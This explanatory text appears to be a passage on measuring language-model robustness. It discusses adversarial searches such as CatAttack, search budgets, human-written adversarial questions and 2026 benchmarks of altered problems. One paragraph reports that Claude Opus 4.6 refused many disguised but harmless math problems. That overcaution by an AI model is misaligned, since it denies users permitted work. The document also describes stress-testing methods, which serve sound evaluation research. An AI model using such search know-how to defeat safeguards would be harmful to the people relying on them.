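Retesting the lowest-scoring rewording on new questions removes the bias. Its expected score is then the model's true accuracy with that rewording, because the bad luck that helped to select it doesn't carry over. In the example, the expected score returns to 80%. If the rewording really lowers accuracy by 10 points, the new score will be about 70%. The tester should also run the original wording on the new questions, in case they are harder. Trying another set of questions when the result disappoints would bring the bias back.

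The problem also affects searches on single questions. Suppose V3 gives a wrong answer 2% of the time to a problem that it usually solves. Over 20 attempts with harmless additions, the chance of at least one wrong answer is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

which is close to the 35% success rate of the CatAttack search. This doesn't prove that the search found only random errors, since nobody knows V3's error rate on repeated attempts, and the errors may be concentrated in a few hard problems. But the 35% means little without a control in which V3 answers each unaltered problem 20 times.

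The same calculation accounts for R1's threefold increase. At an error rate of 1.5%, three independent tries would produce at least one error on

1 − 0.985³ ≈ 4.4%

of problems, compared with the reported 4.5%. The results for single sentences are better evidence. The suggestion of 175 doubled R1's error rate to 3%, or from about three problems in 225 to about seven. R1 still answered 97% correctly, so even a real effect of this size would barely change its score.

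A control can show how much of a drop in accuracy comes from the particular words added to a question. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) added empty phrases to questions, using words found to strongly influence the model. Four such phrases combined cut its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, while a combination of phrases made from words with little influence cut it only to 27.1%. Most of the drop therefore came from the choice of words, not from adding text or counting several attempts together.

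### Failure rate against search cost

The failure rate found by a search depends on how hard someone searched, so it means little unless the search effort is also reported. Timbers and colleagues proposed judging a game player partly by how much training an opponent needs to exploit it, and testers can do the same for language models. Let F(B) be the share of fresh questions that a model gets wrong under the best attack found with a search budget B. F(0) is the model's ordinary error rate, and F(B) − F(0) is the increase due to the search. Testers can plot F against B to report a curve instead of a single score.

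With invented numbers, two models might compare like this:

| Queries used in the search | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 14% |
| 100 | 12% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 22% |

A is better on the ordinary benchmark and still better after a brief search, but a determined opponent would much rather face A.

Two results in Go show how an attack's success rate can rise with the compute used to train the adversary. Against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a cyclic adversary trained with 4.7% as much compute as KataGo won 64.6% of games, and one trained with 14% as much won 95.7%. CatAttack used at most 20 × 1,618 = 32,360 attempts on V3, plus the checking, to find sentences that at best doubled a very low error rate.

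The budget should include failed attempts, queries to substitute models and people's time. A report should also state what access the searcher had. Fluri and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a legal case involves a human rights violation. When they paraphrased a randomly chosen fact in each case, the prediction changed only if the model had been close to undecided. Paraphrasing the fact that the model's last attention layer weighted most heavily reversed half of its predictions of no violation. Both tests changed one fact per case, but the second required access to the model's internal calculations.

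Search results also vary by chance. In chess, Fluri and colleagues ran the same genetic search for inconsistent ratings three times, and the share of positions with a gap above 0.75 between ratings was 0.09%, 0.2% and 0.08%. A single run could have underestimated the rate of serious failures by more than half, so testers should repeat the search and report the spread. The genetic search found gaps above 0.05 less often than random sampling did (8.9% against 15.0%) because it targeted large gaps.

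### Questions written by people to fool a model

Before language models could write good test questions, people searched for failures themselves. *Dynabench* (2021) describes an online platform where people try to write questions that a live model will answer wrongly. The aim was to keep collecting new questions as models improved, rather than rely on a fixed test.

The success rate and the time taken measure how hard it is to find a model's failures. In the later rounds of ANLI, a project on whether one sentence follows from another, fewer than one in ten attempts by crowd workers produced a verified error. In another project, Beat the AI, writers took longer to produce each valid question against stronger models. People also scored lower on those questions, so some of the extra difficulty was not specific to the models.

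Tedeschi and colleagues object in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that questions collected this way depend on the model under attack. The questions may give too much weight to rare cases, and the writers may "overfit" the model by returning to a few of its weaknesses. The objection is strong if the questions serve as a general benchmark, because a model that the writers attacked will do worse on them than an equally good model they didn't attack.

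It matters less if the aim is to learn how one particular model fails, since the questions are then supposed to fit that model. But the writers may find one weakness and stop looking for others. *Dynatask* (2022), a later paper about the platform, reports that one project added prompts that encouraged its writers to produce more natural and varied questions.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

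The strongest models of 2026 tend to lose less accuracy when researchers alter questions, but neither size nor longer reasoning reliably prevents failures. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) disguised problems from the AIME mathematics exam in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or writing the text in a zigzag, and told the models how to decode most of them. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B, both open-weight models.

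Claude Opus 4.6's score dropped by 52%, mainly because it refused to answer many of the disguised problems. Those refusals shouldn't count as failures of mathematical reasoning. Part of the open-weight models' drops may also come from answers that were cut off, because Golikov and colleagues limited each answer to 32,000 tokens and marked any that reached the limit as wrong. They consider decoding the problems trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they report no human scores.

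In studies that add irrelevant rules to logic problems, the strongest models are again among the most robust, but below them, a better or larger model is not always more robust. In *QMFOL* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort were among the models that declined least. Qwen3.5-27B reasoned better than DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode but was less robust. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model stayed at 100% with 128 irrelevant rules, while a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model fell to 65% with 64.

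In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 11 datasets, adding random documents, unrelated chats or misleading text written to resemble the question. With the misleading text, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 38.3% and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell by 35.4%. In the Qwen3 family, the larger model's score fell slightly less than the smaller model's, by 40.5% compared with 43.9%.

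The paper's headline drop of up to 80% depends on how it averages. It uses the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull down sharply:

H = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

An 8-billion-parameter model fell from 32.4 to 6.3 by this measure, largely because its score on one customer-service task fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Its ordinary mean fell 45%, from 48.5 to 26.8. Losses also varied by type of task. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 4.5 points on AIME but 51 on a test of answering questions from several documents, where a plausible false document might mislead even a careful person.

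Lee and colleagues also report that longer reasoning is associated with lower accuracy when the added text resembles the question. Confusing text could both lengthen the reasoning and cause the errors, so this doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused them. A fairer test is to give the same model the same questions with different amounts of reasoning. When Gu and Chen did this with GPT-5.4, more reasoning made its answers much more consistent on nested negatives but much less consistent on questions about "all" and "some". Step-by-step reasoning only slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's losses from altered words.

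When *DAGGER* (2026) added irrelevant details to mathematics problems in Bangla, reasoning models did better than standard models, but they still lost 14 to 20 points and used about five times as many tokens. Long answers may also make models less accurate. When Golikov and colleagues asked for solutions to several unrelated, unaltered problems in one response, every open-weight model they tested, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem.

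Targeted training can improve a model's handling of misleading text more than increasing its size. Lee and colleagues raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score with misleading text from 24.6 to 33.4 by rewarding it for identifying useful information as well as for correct answers. Training it to imitate example answers lowered the average to 16.7. They generated the misleading text for training and testing in the same way, so the gain doesn't show how well the trained model would handle a new kind of misleading text.

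These results show how often current models fail under a chosen type of alteration. None of them comes from a search aimed at the model under test, so they don't show how much effort it would take to find worse failures.

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a tester tries 300 randomly chosen alterations and the model passes every time. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%, so the rate is probably below 1% for alterations chosen in the same way. This helps estimate average-case performance, but it sets no limit on what a guided search might find.

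A guided search can fail because it never finds a first success to learn from. Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary against chess networks saved at different stages of training. It learned to exploit the network saved at 50,000 training steps, but not those saved at 100,000 steps or later. They suspected that the adversary failed because it had no wins to learn from, not because the later networks were hard to exploit.

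A search on a language model has the same problem if the only feedback is that every answer is right. The tester can look for smaller signs of progress, such as a fall in the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, or start with a weaker model, as CatAttack did. Running the search on a model with a known weakness also helps. If the search misses that weakness, the tester can learn almost nothing from its failure on other models. If it finds the weakness with little effort but finds nothing on the new model, that is some evidence that the new model is harder to exploit by that method with similar effort.
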